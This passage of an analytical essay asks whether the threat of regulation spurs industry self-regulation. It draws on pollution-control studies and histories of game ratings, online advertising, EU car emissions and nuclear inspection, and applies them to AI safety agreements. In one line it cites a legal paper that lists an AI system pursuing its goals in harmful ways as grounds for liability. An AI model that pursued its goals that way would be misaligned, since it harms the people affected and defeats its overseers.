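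Many laws pass before their details are settled. Suppose a new law requires safety audits and gives an agency a year to define them. The agency's own system would cost each developer 100. The developers could build a shared system now for 70 each, and the agency might accept it as compliance. If the agency refused, each developer could reuse half of the work, saving 35 on the official system, and would pay 135 in total. Building the shared system would have the lower expected cost if the chance of acceptance were at least 54%.

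Developers could also agree on a written standard and wait for the agency's decision before building anything. If drafting cost each developer 3 and an accepted standard saved it 30, drafting would be worthwhile whenever the chance of acceptance was above 10%. So firms can still have a reason to agree after a law passes, if the agreement could shape its details. But Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell found that leading firms can weaken a future standard by committing early, so society may not benefit.

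### How voluntary practice can prepare a law

Wildeford sees voluntary commitments as a way to find out which rules would work. AI rules are hard to write because researchers don't yet understand many of AI's harms well and the safeguards are new. If companies have already tried a practice, legislators have some evidence that requiring it would be feasible. Wildeford contrasts this approach with the US National Environmental Policy Act, whose reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects.

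The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues don't contradict this view, because participants could only support or oppose a strict law, and couldn't choose to make the voluntary programme compulsory. An official who no longer wanted to ban plastic packaging might still have supported a law requiring every manufacturer to use 70% recycled content. Such a law would be most attractive when only half the companies had joined the programme, because it would then bind the other half.

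A voluntary agreement could make a strict law less likely and a milder one more likely. Some US state laws on AI resemble what leading developers were already doing. Researchers would have to compare the contents of bills from before and after an agreement, as well as count how many passed, to tell whether the agreement delayed regulation or prepared the way for it.

Voluntary practice can also affect the law through the courts. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. According to Wildeford, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, argues that existing liability law can already hold AI companies accountable for damage. It considers three cases:

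- careless development, such as an AI system that creates a destructive computer worm;
- an AI system that pursues its goals in harmful ways;
- a failure to take reasonable precautions against misuse.

Wildeford adds that courts often judge reasonable care by what similar companies do. A practice can become the benchmark if companies consistently use it against a recognised risk, experts generally approve of it and it is common in the industry, even if some companies don't follow it. A developer that never signed an agreement could then face a lawsuit for failing to do what its rivals agreed to do.

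The risk of liability could make it less attractive for developers to stay out of a safety agreement. Suppose safety testing costs a developer 3, and skipping it creates a 4% chance of an accident costing 100 that testing would have prevented. If courts would hold the developer liable because testing had become normal, skipping it would save 3 but cost 4 on average. Without that liability, the developer would skip the tests.

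But the same prospect could make developers reluctant to agree on demanding practices, because a court may expect them to follow any practice that becomes common. Agreeing on weak practices might not protect them either, if courts also listen to experts who consider those practices inadequate.

Wildeford cites no case in which a court has used voluntary commitments to judge whether an AI developer took reasonable care, so this is still a prediction. Lawsuits also usually come after harm, and Wildeford warns that a severe enough AI accident might leave no chance to learn from it. Even if courts do enforce common practice, developers may want different things from an agreement depending on whether they expect lawsuits or a new statute. Evidence that a practice is workable and widely used helps a company show in court that it took reasonable care, but it also helps legislators who want to make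 the practice compulsory.

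## What does the evidence from pollution control show?

Pollution control offers evidence of what firms actually did, whereas the survey experiments by Malhotra and colleagues measured how people reacted to imagined promises. A 1986 US law makes factories report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals each year, and the government first published the figures in June 1989. Researchers have used these figures to test whether firms pollute less when a law looks more likely, and whether members of voluntary programmes clean up faster than other firms.

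### Did a greater threat bring less pollution?

Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory of self-regulation on releases of 17 toxic chemicals in US states from 1987 to 1992. Total releases fell by 40%, although, according to the paper, no regulation yet covered these chemicals. If firms were acting to avoid a law, releases should have been lowest in the states where campaigners could most easily get one passed.

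They measured this threat by the number of members of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, per thousand residents of each state. The average was 2.2, and states ranged from 0.3 to 8.2. They compared this with releases per dollar of goods shipped by seven polluting industries, so that a state didn't seem more polluting just because it had many factories.

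Pollution may also affect how many people join conservation groups, so a simple comparison of membership and releases could mislead. Maxwell and colleagues therefore used two-stage least squares. They first predicted each state's membership from facts such as its residents' education and its Republican vote in 1988. They then tested whether states with higher predicted membership had lower releases, controlling for income, population, land and water area, the size of the polluting industries and the general trend over time.

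In the 1998 version of the paper, each extra member per thousand residents was associated with a release rate 0.018 lower, about 5% of the average rate of 0.357. The effect is statistically significant at the 5% level but modest. The general trend was a fall of 0.033 a year, nearly twice as much. Release rates also fell faster in states with more members. Each extra member per thousand was associated with an additional fall of 0.039 between 1987 and 1992, about 11% of the average rate.

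### What does group membership measure?

Conservation groups make it easier to campaign for a law, so their membership is a reasonable sign of the regulatory threat. But it also reflects how much local people dislike pollution. A factory manager in an environmentally minded state might cut releases to please neighbours and employees, even without any threat of regulation.

In the first-stage results, dirtier states had fewer members of conservation groups. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that people who care about the environment may choose to live in cleaner states, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of membership on pollution. Their method corrects for this only if education and voting affect pollution solely through membership. That is doubtful, because a state with many graduates may also have newer factories that make different products, and those factories could be cleaner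 even if the state had no conservation groups.

Membership may also reflect how strictly officials enforce existing laws. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found that factories in states with more Sierra Club members faced somewhat more enforcement actions under the Clean Air Act, although the evidence was fairly weak. Environmental groups can report violations and press officials to act on them. A company in such a state might cut its pollution because it fears enforcement of current law, regardless of whether it expects new laws.

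Publishing the figures in 1989 could also have affected firms in other ways. Maxwell and colleagues cite Hamilton's finding that the firms in the reports lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures came out. Konar and Cohen found that the firms whose shares fell most later cut their releases more than others in their industry. Maxwell and colleagues take this as a sign that disclosure made regulation more likely, but investors may also have feared lawsuits.

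The state study is therefore good evidence that factories pollute less where the environmental movement is strong, but weaker evidence that the prospect of a law is the reason. It also can't test the model's most surprising prediction, that firms may suddenly abandon restraint when a law becomes hard to avoid, because its main estimate assumes that each extra conservation group member has the same effect, however many there already are. Maxwell and colleagues mention that firms in states with very strong conservation groups, such as California, might have given up on self-regulation because they thought a law was inevitable, but don't test this.

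### How much did the 33/50 programme achieve?

In February 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals. Its 33/50 programme was named after its targets of a 33% cut by 1992 and a 50% cut by 1995, compared with 1988. Companies that joined had to file a plan, and more than 82% of them set specific targets. In return, they got some favourable publicity and limited technical help. Companies faced no penalty for staying out or for missing the targets.

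Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 42% between 1991 and 1994, compared with 22% for the other chemicals that factories had to report. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that the programme may have worked as a warning that federal regulation of these chemicals was becoming more likely.

However, two of the chemicals damage the ozone layer, and governments were already phasing them out under the Montreal Protocol. Innes and Sam report that releases of all 17 fell by over 52% between 1990 and 1996, but by a little over 45% without those two. Releases of other chemicals fell by about 25%. Existing law, rather than the programme or the prospect of a law, may therefore explain about a quarter of the gap between the 17 chemicals and the others.

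Companies that never joined also cut their releases of the 17 chemicals over those years, by 43% compared with 59% for participants. Much of the reduction would probably have happened without any pledges. The threat of regulation could explain the large cuts in both groups, since a law would have covered them both. Cheaper substitutes for the chemicals could also explain them.

Innes and Sam followed 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995 to isolate the programme's effect. They allowed for differences such as size and research spending, and for the possibility that firms already planning cuts were more likely to join. They estimated that joining reduced participants' releases by over 45% of their 1990 level, and that at least 70% of this effect came in the first year. Khanna and Damon had earlier estimated the reduction at less than 19%. Vidovic and Khanna argued that the effect disappears once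 researchers account for changes over time.

The 45% estimate looks too high. If participants cut their releases by 59% and the programme caused 45 points of that, they would have cut them by only about 14% without it, far less than the 43% that non-participants achieved. The comparison is rough, because the figures cover slightly different years and companies, and Innes and Sam gave more weight to more toxic chemicals.

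Their method may explain the problem. They measured releases in pounds and assumed that anything that affected all firms in a given year changed each firm's releases by the same number of pounds. But participants released nearly eight times as much as non-participants on average. If every firm had cut its releases by 40%, participants would have cut nearly eight times as many pounds, and the difference could have looked like an effect of the programme.

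### Did regulators reward the firms that joined?

Innes and Sam found that joining 33/50 reduced inspections and enforcement actions, although the EPA said that joining would make no difference to how it enforced the law. They estimated that by 1995, participation had reduced a facility's chance of being inspected in a given year by 26%, and its chance of facing an enforcement action by 44%. With a different method, the estimated fall in the number of inspections was 37%.

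The enforcement result is more convincing than the inspection result. Before any adjustment, enforcement actions per facility rose less among participants than among other firms, but inspections per facility rose by almost the same amount in both groups. The estimated fall in inspections therefore depends on how well Innes and Sam adjusted for other differences between the groups, especially the much larger size of participating firms.

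Firms that had faced enforcement actions from regulators were also more likely to join. About 42% of participants had faced one in 1989 or 1990, compared with 10% of non-participants. After adjusting for size and other differences, Innes and Sam estimated that a past enforcement action made a firm 12 percentage points more likely to join.

The 33/50 programme had no formal penalties, but firms may still have had something to gain from regulators by joining. They probably wanted gentler treatment under existing law rather than to prevent a new law. AI developers that face few inspections under existing law would have little reason to join a voluntary agreement for that reward.

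### Separating a programme from a threatened law

Metal finishers plate and coat metal parts, and most are small companies with a single facility. In 1995, the EPA proposed wastewater limits for a group of industries that included metal finishing. While that rule was pending, the agency, the industry and other interested groups negotiated the Strategic Goals Program, which began at the end of 1997. Its seven goals for 2002 included halving water use and cutting releases of organic chemicals by 90% from 1992 levels. Members got free environmental audits, technical advice and detailed comparisons with other members.

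The EPA proposed a stricter version of the rule in 2001 but exempted metal finishers from the final version in 2003, after its analysis showed the rule would close half of the industry's independent workshops. So these companies faced a specific law that might or might not take effect throughout the programme.

Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, compared 65 facilities that joined the programme before 2000 with 134 that did not. The two groups already differed before the programme, and facilities already planning to clean up might have been more likely to join. The researchers therefore predicted each facility's chance of joining from characteristics such as location and trade association membership, and tested whether facilities with a higher chance made larger cuts.

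The study measured the threat by the share of a facility's air emissions that came from chemicals the rule would have limited. The rule concerned water, but processes that release these chemicals into water often release them into the air too. A facility that reduced this share became less vulnerable to the rule.

The table gives their main estimates for total air emissions as percentages. The middle column shows the change in emissions if the share of threatened chemicals fell by 10 percentage points, and the last column shows the difference for a facility with a 10-point higher chance of joining the programme.

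| Period | Share of threatened chemicals 10 points lower | Chance of joining 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 to 2002–03 | 27% lower | 13% lower, but not statistically significant |
| 1995–96 to 1999–2000 | 34% lower | 21% higher |
| 1999–2000 to 2002–03 | 18% lower | 26% lower |

Over the whole period, emissions cuts were strongly linked to the threat of regulation but not clearly linked to the programme. When Brouhle and colleagues split the period in two, members did worse than non-members at first and better later. They suggest, among other explanations, that a greater threat of regulation pressed members to show that the programme worked. The stricter proposal of 2001 fits that explanation, but members also had to meet their goals by 2002 and may have left much of the work until near the deadline.

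The result for the threat is weaker than it looks because the study measures the threat using the emissions themselves. Suppose a facility releases 60 pounds of threatened chemicals and 40 pounds of others, then switches to a cheaper solvent that cuts the threatened chemicals to 20 pounds. Its total falls from 100 to 60 pounds, and the threatened share falls from 60% to 33%. The study would link this cut to the threat of the law, even if the facility's managers had never heard of the proposed rule.

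The estimates suggest that chemicals threatened with regulation accounted for much of the change in emissions, as one would expect if facilities were preparing for the rule. But every facility in the study belonged to the same industry and faced the same proposal. Comparing them with facilities in a similar industry that the proposal didn't cover would give a better estimate of the threat's effect.

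Research on other programmes is also mixed. Brouhle and colleagues cite evidence that the EPA's Green Lights programme reduced participants' emissions. But a study of Climate Challenge found that participants improved no more than other firms, and possibly less. Another study found that Climate Wise reduced participants' fuel use only for its first few years.

Far fewer studies have tested the threat of regulation itself, and Brouhle and colleagues knew of only a few. In one of these, Anton and colleagues found that regulatory pressure influenced which environmental management systems firms adopted but did not directly affect their emissions.

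### What did an agreement without penalties achieve?

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's self-regulation programme, shows how firms behave when they write the rules and nobody punishes those that break them. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but didn't specify how much pollution a company had to cut. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper.

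In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox studied about 1,500 chemical companies with 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted releases by toxicity and compared each facility's releases with the level expected for its size and type of production, so that a large factory wouldn't count as badly run just because it released more than a small one. They found no evidence that membership in Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, made companies improve faster.

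King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. Members could still embarrass each other in private meetings, and the trade association offered help to those that fell behind. One board member described this approach as gentle, with no threat of punishment behind it.

The study does not prove that penalties would have solved the problem, because Responsible Care had both vague terms and weak enforcement. With precise targets, members might have improved even without penalties. The programme may also have helped companies outside it, since members were supposed to train their suppliers and customers. Comparing members with non-members would then understate the programme's effect.

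Responsible Care later became stricter. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that the industry answered its critics by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so their results don't cover these reforms.

King argued in a later article from the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, and often have outsiders check compliance. On this view, the threat of regulation has to continue after firms sign an agreement. If legislators lose interest once companies sign, as the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest they might, the agreement could lose the pressure that makes it work.

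### Did the prospect of a law make firms more willing to agree?

Most of this research is about emissions, which a firm can cut without agreeing to anything. The state study by Maxwell and colleagues doesn't distinguish between firms that acted alone and firms that acted together. In the 33/50 programme, companies shared overall targets, but each made its own pledge to the EPA. Only about 13% of the invited companies joined (1,294 of 10,167), although they produced 59% of the releases in 1990.

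Innes and Sam's results on who joined 33/50 hint that a threat encourages participation only up to a point. Firms were more likely to join if they operated in states with more Sierra Club members, but the effect weakened as membership rose. For a firm with average releases, the estimated chance of joining peaked at a membership score between 3.0 and 3.7, depending on the version of the analysis, and then fell. The average score was about 2.4, so some firms were probably past the peak.

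We would expect this pattern if firms stop trying to forestall a law they think is inevitable. But the doubts about using membership to measure the threat apply here too. States with strong environmental groups may also have had stricter laws already, leaving firms less to offer in a voluntary programme.

The metal finishers provide a more direct test, because Brouhle and colleagues knew which facilities the proposed rule would affect most. A facility whose emissions all came from chemicals threatened with regulation was 11 to 20 percentage points more likely to join the programme than one that emitted none of them. This result was statistically significant only when the researchers left out facilities that had not reported emissions in 1993. Membership of the industry's trade association had a larger and more reliable effect, raising the chance of joining the programme by at least 33 percentage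 points.

It is harder to tell which companies agreed to Responsible Care willingly. The trade association made the programme a condition of membership, so a company might have accepted the codes to keep benefits such as lobbying. King and Lenox found that larger, better-known and more polluting companies were more likely to be members, and that this pattern didn't change much after 1990. They compared companies within one industry, so they could not show whether the threat of regulation had made the industry write a code.

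Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that citizens and government considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. This suggests that outside pressure makes industries more willing to agree on standards, but public distrust could have this effect even without the prospect of regulation.

The metal finishers' negotiations are the clearest case in this research of an agreement reached under the threat of a particular law. Brouhle and colleagues cite an account that names the threat as one reason the parties reached a consensus. However, *A Strategic Goals Update* (2003), an article in the industry's own journal, *Plating & Surface Finishing*, describes the programme as a "quid pro quo" in which firms would go beyond their legal duties in exchange for more flexible regulation. Companies may therefore have joined partly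 to make existing rules easier to comply with, a reason they would have had even if the EPA had never proposed a new one.

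## What happened in other industries when the threat of law rose, faded or was carried out?

The histories of four industries show more directly than emissions figures when rivals reach an agreement and when they abandon one. None can prove that the prospect of a law caused what followed, but the order of events makes some explanations more likely than others.

### Video games: a threat with a way out

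Before Congress took an interest in violent video games, the console makers dealt with them separately. Nintendo censored games on its platforms, while Sega introduced its own ratings (Associations Now, *Four Ways Ratings Changed Videogames Forever*, 2019). Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held a hearing on the subject on 9 December 1993. They had proposed a law to set up a five-member panel that would create a warning system for parents. Kohl said, "If you don't do something about it, we will" (Education Week, 1993).

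Earlier that day, a coalition of more than 100 companies had announced plans for a voluntary rating system. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that they acted to head off a mandatory federal one. The senators said they would keep working on their bill to make sure the industry followed through, and they introduced it on 3 February 1994.

The bill gave companies a chance to avoid a mandatory standard. Under the House version, a new commission would work with the industry on a voluntary standard and judge whether it was good enough, according to ProPublica's *H.R.3785*. In April 1994 the industry launched a trade association to run its ratings. Supermarket News' *Rating System Gets 2 Senators' Votes* reports that twelve major game makers, including Sega and Nintendo, formed the association. The senators praised its system and were more critical of a rival one that software publishers had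 proposed for computer games. The last major action on the House bill was on 24 May 1994, and it never became law.

This is close to a pure case of forestalling. The threat was conditional, legislators said what would satisfy them, and they kept the bill pending until they had seen the result. At least one company, Sega, was already rating its games before the hearing, so the idea didn't come from the senators. But the industry had no common system, and under the threat it went from separate policies to a joint body in about four months.

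Customer pressure is the best rival explanation. Toys R Us, Wal-Mart and Blockbuster Video all planned to take part in the new rating system, and shops that feared angry parents might have demanded ratings without any bill. Large retailers could also enforce the system by refusing to stock unrated games. But the companies made their announcement on the day of the hearing, which suggests that Congress at least decided the timing.

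Video game ratings have lasted, but the threat of law never fully went away, so this case can't show whether the ratings would have survived without it. When the industry's rating board turned 20, the head of one game studio said that games had been "under threat of governmental regulation for years" and credited the ratings with protecting the industry (Makuch, *ESRB Turns 20, Former US Senator Praises the Group*).

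A later bill shows how a prospective law can instead discourage voluntary ratings. In 2001 Lieberman proposed fines of up to $11,000 for companies that marketed adult-rated media to minors. Jack Valenti, who led the film industry's trade association and was lobbying against the bill, objected that it would punish producers who rated their films and spare those who didn't. According to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute, he predicted that the industry would inevitably abandon its voluntary ratings. Congress never passed the bill, so nobody tested the prediction. But the bill would have given producers a reason not to rate their films, and a law that held AI developers to their own safety frameworks would give them a similar reason not to have one.

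### Online advertising: the threat fades

In the late 1990s, advertising networks began to track people across websites with cookies, small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser. The FTC invited the networks to discuss self-regulation in the spring of 1999, and that November they announced the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI).

Its rules, published in July 2000, required members to let people opt out of profiling. Members also needed a person's consent before attaching a name to browsing records they had collected anonymously. They could not use sensitive personal information, such as medical or financial data, for profiling. Either an independent body would check compliance, or members would undergo audits and publish the results.

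The FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000) praised the NAI's rules but still asked Congress for a law. NAI members earned over 90% of the industry's revenue, but only a law could bind other existing companies, new ones, and members that left. The FTC also proposed that following an approved private code should count as complying with the law, and thought the NAI's rules had a good case for approval. In the terms used earlier, the FTC was offering a high carry-over in advance.

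The FTC issued the report by a vote of 4 to 1. The dissenter, Orson Swindle, feared that calling for a law would "create an incentive for industry to discontinue seeking self-regulatory solutions". Later events provide a rough test of his argument that the expectation of a law discourages private agreement.

Congress passed no law. On 4 October 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was "too soon to conclude that we can fashion workable legislation" (FTC, 2001). The table shows what happened to the NAI's membership. The figures come from *The Network Advertising Initiative* (Dixon, 2007). Dixon pieced them together from archived web pages because the NAI kept no list of past members.

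| Date | Full members | Associate members, who did not have to follow the rules |
|---|---|---|
| November 1999 | 10 | 0 |
| November 2000 | 12 | 0 |
| November 2001 | 5 | 0 |
| November 2002 | 2 | 3 |
| November 2003 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2004 | 4 | 2 |
| November 2005 | 7 | 17 |
| November 2006 | 8 | 17 |
| August 2007 | 10 | 0 |

Swindle's fear did not come true, at least at first. Four months after the FTC asked for a law, the NAI had two more members than a year earlier. It shrank as a law became less likely. Dixon, who runs the World Privacy Forum, a consumer group, concludes that the NAI began to fail once outside pressure eased.

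The membership figures alone don't justify that conclusion, because the dot-com crash came at the same time. FTC staff noted in *Self-Regulatory Principles For Online Behavioral Advertising* (2009) that many advertising networks had gone out of business by the early 2000s. Others merged, including 24/7 Media and Real Media, which are listed as separate members in 2000 and as one company by 2004. The timing also fits Dixon's account poorly. A month after Muris spoke, the NAI had already lost more than half its members, although companies may have sensed the change of mood before he spoke.

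The crash may have reduced the chance of a privacy law as well as the number of members. Muris argued that the internet's slowing growth made it more important to understand what such a law would cost, according to Chief Marketer's *FTC Chairman Calls for Moderate Privacy Agenda* (2001).

The recovery also fits the growth of the market better than the threat of law. Full membership rose from two to eight between 2003 and 2006, mostly before the FTC returned to the subject at hearings in November 2006. Spending on online advertising grew from $6 billion in 2002 to over $16.6 billion in 2006.

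The NAI's enforcement record is better evidence that the fading threat mattered. An outside company, TRUSTe, handled complaints about the NAI. In 2002 it published how many complaints it received and what most of them were about. From 2003 it reported only the complaints it had resolved, from 2005 it stopped giving their subjects, and from September 2006 it stopped mentioning the NAI. TRUSTe was itself an associate member of the NAI in 2005. Dixon found no public sign that anyone had carried out the required audits.

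The rules also did not change. They dealt mainly with ordinary cookies, but by 2007 companies could track people with files that video players stored elsewhere on a computer, which the NAI's opt-out did not affect. A crash might explain why struggling companies cut back on enforcement in 2002, but not why reporting kept shrinking in 2005 and 2006, when the industry was booming and membership was growing.

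Pressure returned in November 2007, when the FTC held a public meeting on the subject. A month later, its staff proposed their own principles. The NAI published a draft of new rules in April 2008 and a final version that December. The new rules extended the security requirements and limited how long members could keep data. In *FTC Staff Revises Self-Regulatory Principles for Online Behavioral Advertising* (2009), the law firm WilmerHale wrote that there was "little doubt" that the FTC's attention and a series of congressional hearings had spurred the industry on.

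But the final rules were weaker than the draft in some respects. The draft had banned the use of certain sensitive information, including information about children, for targeted advertising, but the final version allowed it with consent. The renewed threat of law therefore brought the industry back to its rules without making it accept the strictest terms proposed. The NAI still exists and had more than 100 members in 2017, according to HostingAdvice (2017), and 74 in NAI's *Annual Report* (2025).

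Other privacy programmes of the period help to separate the effect of the legal threat from the effect of the crash. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011) describes a group of companies that sold information for identifying and locating people. The group announced a code in 1997 and disbanded in 2001. The Online Privacy Alliance, which began in 1998 with more than 60 corporations and associations, reported no substantive activity after 2001. Many of these companies did not depend on online advertising, so the collapse of that market is a less convincing explanation in their case.

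The one clear exception is the Better Business Bureau's privacy programme, which made companies submit to outside verification and a complaints procedure. It kept accepting applicants until 2007, about five years after the threat of law had faded, though few companies ever joined (it had 244 in 2000). Perhaps those that joined wanted its seal to reassure their customers.

### European cars: the threat is carried out

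From 1995, European regulators wanted to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars from 185 grams per kilometre to 120. In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised an average of 140 by 2008, a cut of about 25%. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised the same by 2009. The carmakers made these promises to avoid EU legislation, according to IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005). ACEA also agreed to review whether it could cut emissions further, according to CORDIS's *Agreement on CO2 emissions from cars*.

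The European Commission and the industry jointly monitored progress and the Commission published annual reports, so everyone could see how the agreement was going, but there was no penalty if it went badly. Curtis's *For once, some good news about car makers and CO2* reports a complaint from the campaign group Transport & Environment that the promise covered only the industry's average. No single brand was responsible for meeting it, and none gained by doing better. Each carmaker could therefore leave the work to the others, as in the free-riding models.

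For the first few years the industry seemed to be on course. By 2003 the average new car emitted about 163 grams of CO2 per kilometre, almost 12% less than in 1995. The interim targets that DieselNet's *EU* gives for Japanese and Korean makers were no lower than 165. But those targets left the faster cuts for later. The industry had cut about 22 grams in eight years and now had to cut another 23 in five. In Just Auto's *Cars won't make '08 CO2 goal*, a Commission source said European carmakers would probably end up at 145 to 148 grams in 2008, but asked not to be named because it was "politically incorrect" to admit it.

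In February 2007 the Commission concluded that the industry had made progress towards 140 grams, but that the EU would miss its own goal of 120 by 2012 without further measures. In April 2009 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set binding standards. The Commission then stopped monitoring the voluntary promises because the law had replaced them (European Commission, 2009).

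The threat was eventually carried out, but more than ten years passed between the promise and the law. By 2007 the EU had postponed its own 120-gram target, originally meant for 2005, three times, according to Transport & Environment (2007). Delay weakens a threat even if firms are sure that the law will come. At an interest rate of 7%, a cost of 100 in ten years is worth about 51 today. Under Segerson and Miceli's condition, a firm that is certain a law will follow if no agreement is reached would then accept an agreement costing at most 51, rather than 100.

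In the agreement's final years, the prospect of a law crowded out self-regulation but also encouraged carmakers to develop more efficient cars, so its apparent effect depends on which outcome is measured. By 2008 the voluntary agreement was failing. That year carmakers brought out new fuel-saving ranges, such as Volkswagen's BlueMotion, partly in reaction to the coming law, according to Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009).

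The strongest rival explanation is consumer demand. Transport & Environment also mentions record oil prices and new car taxes based on emissions, either of which would make efficient cars more popular. The earlier progress is just as hard to credit to the agreement alone, because the agreement was part of a strategy that also included labelling and taxation (European Commission, 2010). These factors could explain why cars became cleaner, but not why carmakers made a joint promise in 1998 or why regulators replaced it. The threat of a law more naturally explains the promise, while the industry's failure to do enough more naturally explains its replacement.

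### Nuclear power: an agreement beside a regulator

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the American nuclear industry set up its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The industry already had a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and no law or executive order required it to create INPO. Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO and is scathing about the NRC, argues that it did so because the accident made plant owners realise that their plants in effect insured one another under the Price-Anderson Act, the law on liability for nuclear accidents.

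The plants pay for INPO themselves. INPO sent teams of experienced plant operators, who knew from their own work where problems were likely to be, to every nuclear plant in the country. Membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney writes that a plant would find it nearly impossible to get insurance without it. Insurers can therefore deter plants from leaving, which the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme could not do with its members in its first decade.

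Firms that share liability would want to inspect each other, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten companies split the cost of any accident equally, and an accident costs 1,000. An inspection that costs 20 reduces the chance of an accident at one plant from 5% to 2%. This saves the group 30 on average, or 3 per company, so each company gains by paying 2 for the inspection. The plant's owner would not pay for it alone, because it would spend 20 to save 3. If the companies did not share liability, the owner would pay for the inspection itself, but the other nine would gain nothing from it except protection for their reputation. Shared liability therefore makes each company less careful about its own plant and more interested in everyone else's, and inspections keep the arrangement safe.

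INPO has had a close relationship with the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and critics think it has been too close. An overview, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2018), reports their charge that the NRC handed important parts of its authority to INPO. It also cites a count of over 340 times between September 1989 and 1994 that the NRC waived or chose not to enforce its rules. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) blames both the industry and the NRC for decades of delay in fixing known safety problems.

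If the critics are right, private inspections are taking the place of public enforcement, which is crowding out in reverse. The evidence for that is thin. Lobbying may lead a regulator to go easy on an industry whether or not the industry inspects itself, and it may be sensible for the NRC to rely on INPO for work that INPO does well. The two bodies still cooperate, and they jointly prepared NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), a report under an international treaty on nuclear safety.

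The threat of a law explains this case less well than the other three. The accident showed each operator that another company's mistake could ruin it, and that alone was a reason to act. Fear of much stricter regulation is the best rival explanation, but the accident caused that fear too, so the founding of INPO doesn't show which mattered more. INPO's later history is weak evidence for the shared risk. The NAI's enforcement dwindled when its regulator lost interest, while INPO carried on through years in which, according to critics, the NRC was lenient. Nuclear operators still had shared liability and insurers to make them care whether other members kept the rules, and the advertising networks had nothing similar.

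### How closely do these industries resemble AI?

Frontier developers are closest in number to the game makers and the advertising networks. Twelve companies founded the games association, the NAI had twelve members at its first peak, and six companies signed the White House accord of 2026. A group that small can negotiate quickly. But the game makers, unlike the advertising networks, sold through a few large shops that could turn away any company that stayed out. AI developers reach many customers directly. Large corporate buyers or cloud companies could apply similar pressure by refusing models from developers that had not passed an agreed audit, but the accord contains no such request.

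The number of firms outside an agreement matters too. In 2000, NAI members accounted for over 90% of the market by revenue. In 2007, an advertising expert quoted by Dixon estimated that at least 50 companies offered targeted advertising and that about 10 were full NAI members. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures revenue and the other counts companies, and DoubleClick, a founding member, never left. Still, new companies had entered the business without joining, as the FTC had warned they might. AI faces the same risk whenever a newcomer catches up with the leading developers.

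Technology changes faster in AI than in any of the four industries, and such changes can make a code less useful. The NAI's rules named one technique, the cookie, and lost much of their value once companies had others. Game ratings have stayed useful for longer because they describe what a player sees, regardless of the machine the game runs on. An AI agreement that lists particular tests would probably become outdated as quickly as the NAI's rules did. An agreement that only requires a company to have auditors and a board committee, as the White House accord does, will stay current for longer, but a company can comply with it and still test very little. Developers would need to update detailed rules regularly, and the NAI updated its rules only when the FTC returned to the issue.

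Compliance is also harder to measure in AI. A standard test gave cars' emissions in grams per kilometre, so the industry's failure was clear before the deadline, and parents can easily check whether a game has a rating. But outsiders can't see whether an AI developer ran a dangerous-capability test properly or ignored the result. They would have to rely on someone with access to the company, as INPO's inspectors have to a nuclear plant. The evaluators that Anthropic's chief executive proposed to place inside developers would have a similar role. However, most American power companies in 1979 were monopolies in their own areas and lost little by showing a visiting engineer their mistakes. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, so they are unlikely to let each other's staff in, and antitrust law could make doing so risky. Their inspectors would have to come from outside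 the industry, where fewer people have the necessary experience.

The car agreement is the most encouraging precedent for getting foreign competitors to accept a standard. Japanese and Korean makers accepted the same target as the Europeans, with one more year to reach it. The promise applied to cars sold in the EU, wherever they were built, so it didn't hurt these makers in their home markets. The threatened law would have covered the same cars, so foreign makers had as much reason as the Europeans to avoid it. Nuclear operators didn't have to worry about foreign competitors, because a foreign plant can't easily take over a US plant's customers.

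An AI agreement could follow the carmakers' example if it set conditions for the models that companies offer in a country. Such conditions would work less well for risks that arise before a model is on sale, such as theft or an accident during training. A foreign developer that sells nothing in the United States has no reason to fear an American law, and can put its model online for anyone to download. American developers could still agree among themselves, but they would worry more about falling behind.

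These features make online advertising the most similar of the four to AI today. A few companies in a fast-moving business agreed on rules with the government's encouragement, outsiders could hardly check what they did, and members could leave when they liked. AI has the advantage that its companies are far richer than the advertising networks were in 2001 and get much more public attention, but that attention may fade. The NAI's membership grew in the same years that its complaint reports were disappearing, so a list of signatories would have been misleading. If attention to AI fades, the equivalent warning sign would be audit reports that become shorter, later or vaguer while the number of companies in the agreement holds steady.

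Nuclear power shows how a private safety agreement could depend less on political attention, but AI developers share only some of the conditions that made this possible. One developer's accident could damage all of them, through public anger or a hasty law, much as Three Mile Island threatened every nuclear plant. But no law yet makes developers share the cost of an accident. A government that wanted a private agreement to last could require them to carry insurance and contribute to each other's losses after a major accident. They would then have a financial reason to inspect one another whether or not Congress was considering a safety law. But requiring them to share losses would itself take a law, as it did for nuclear power.

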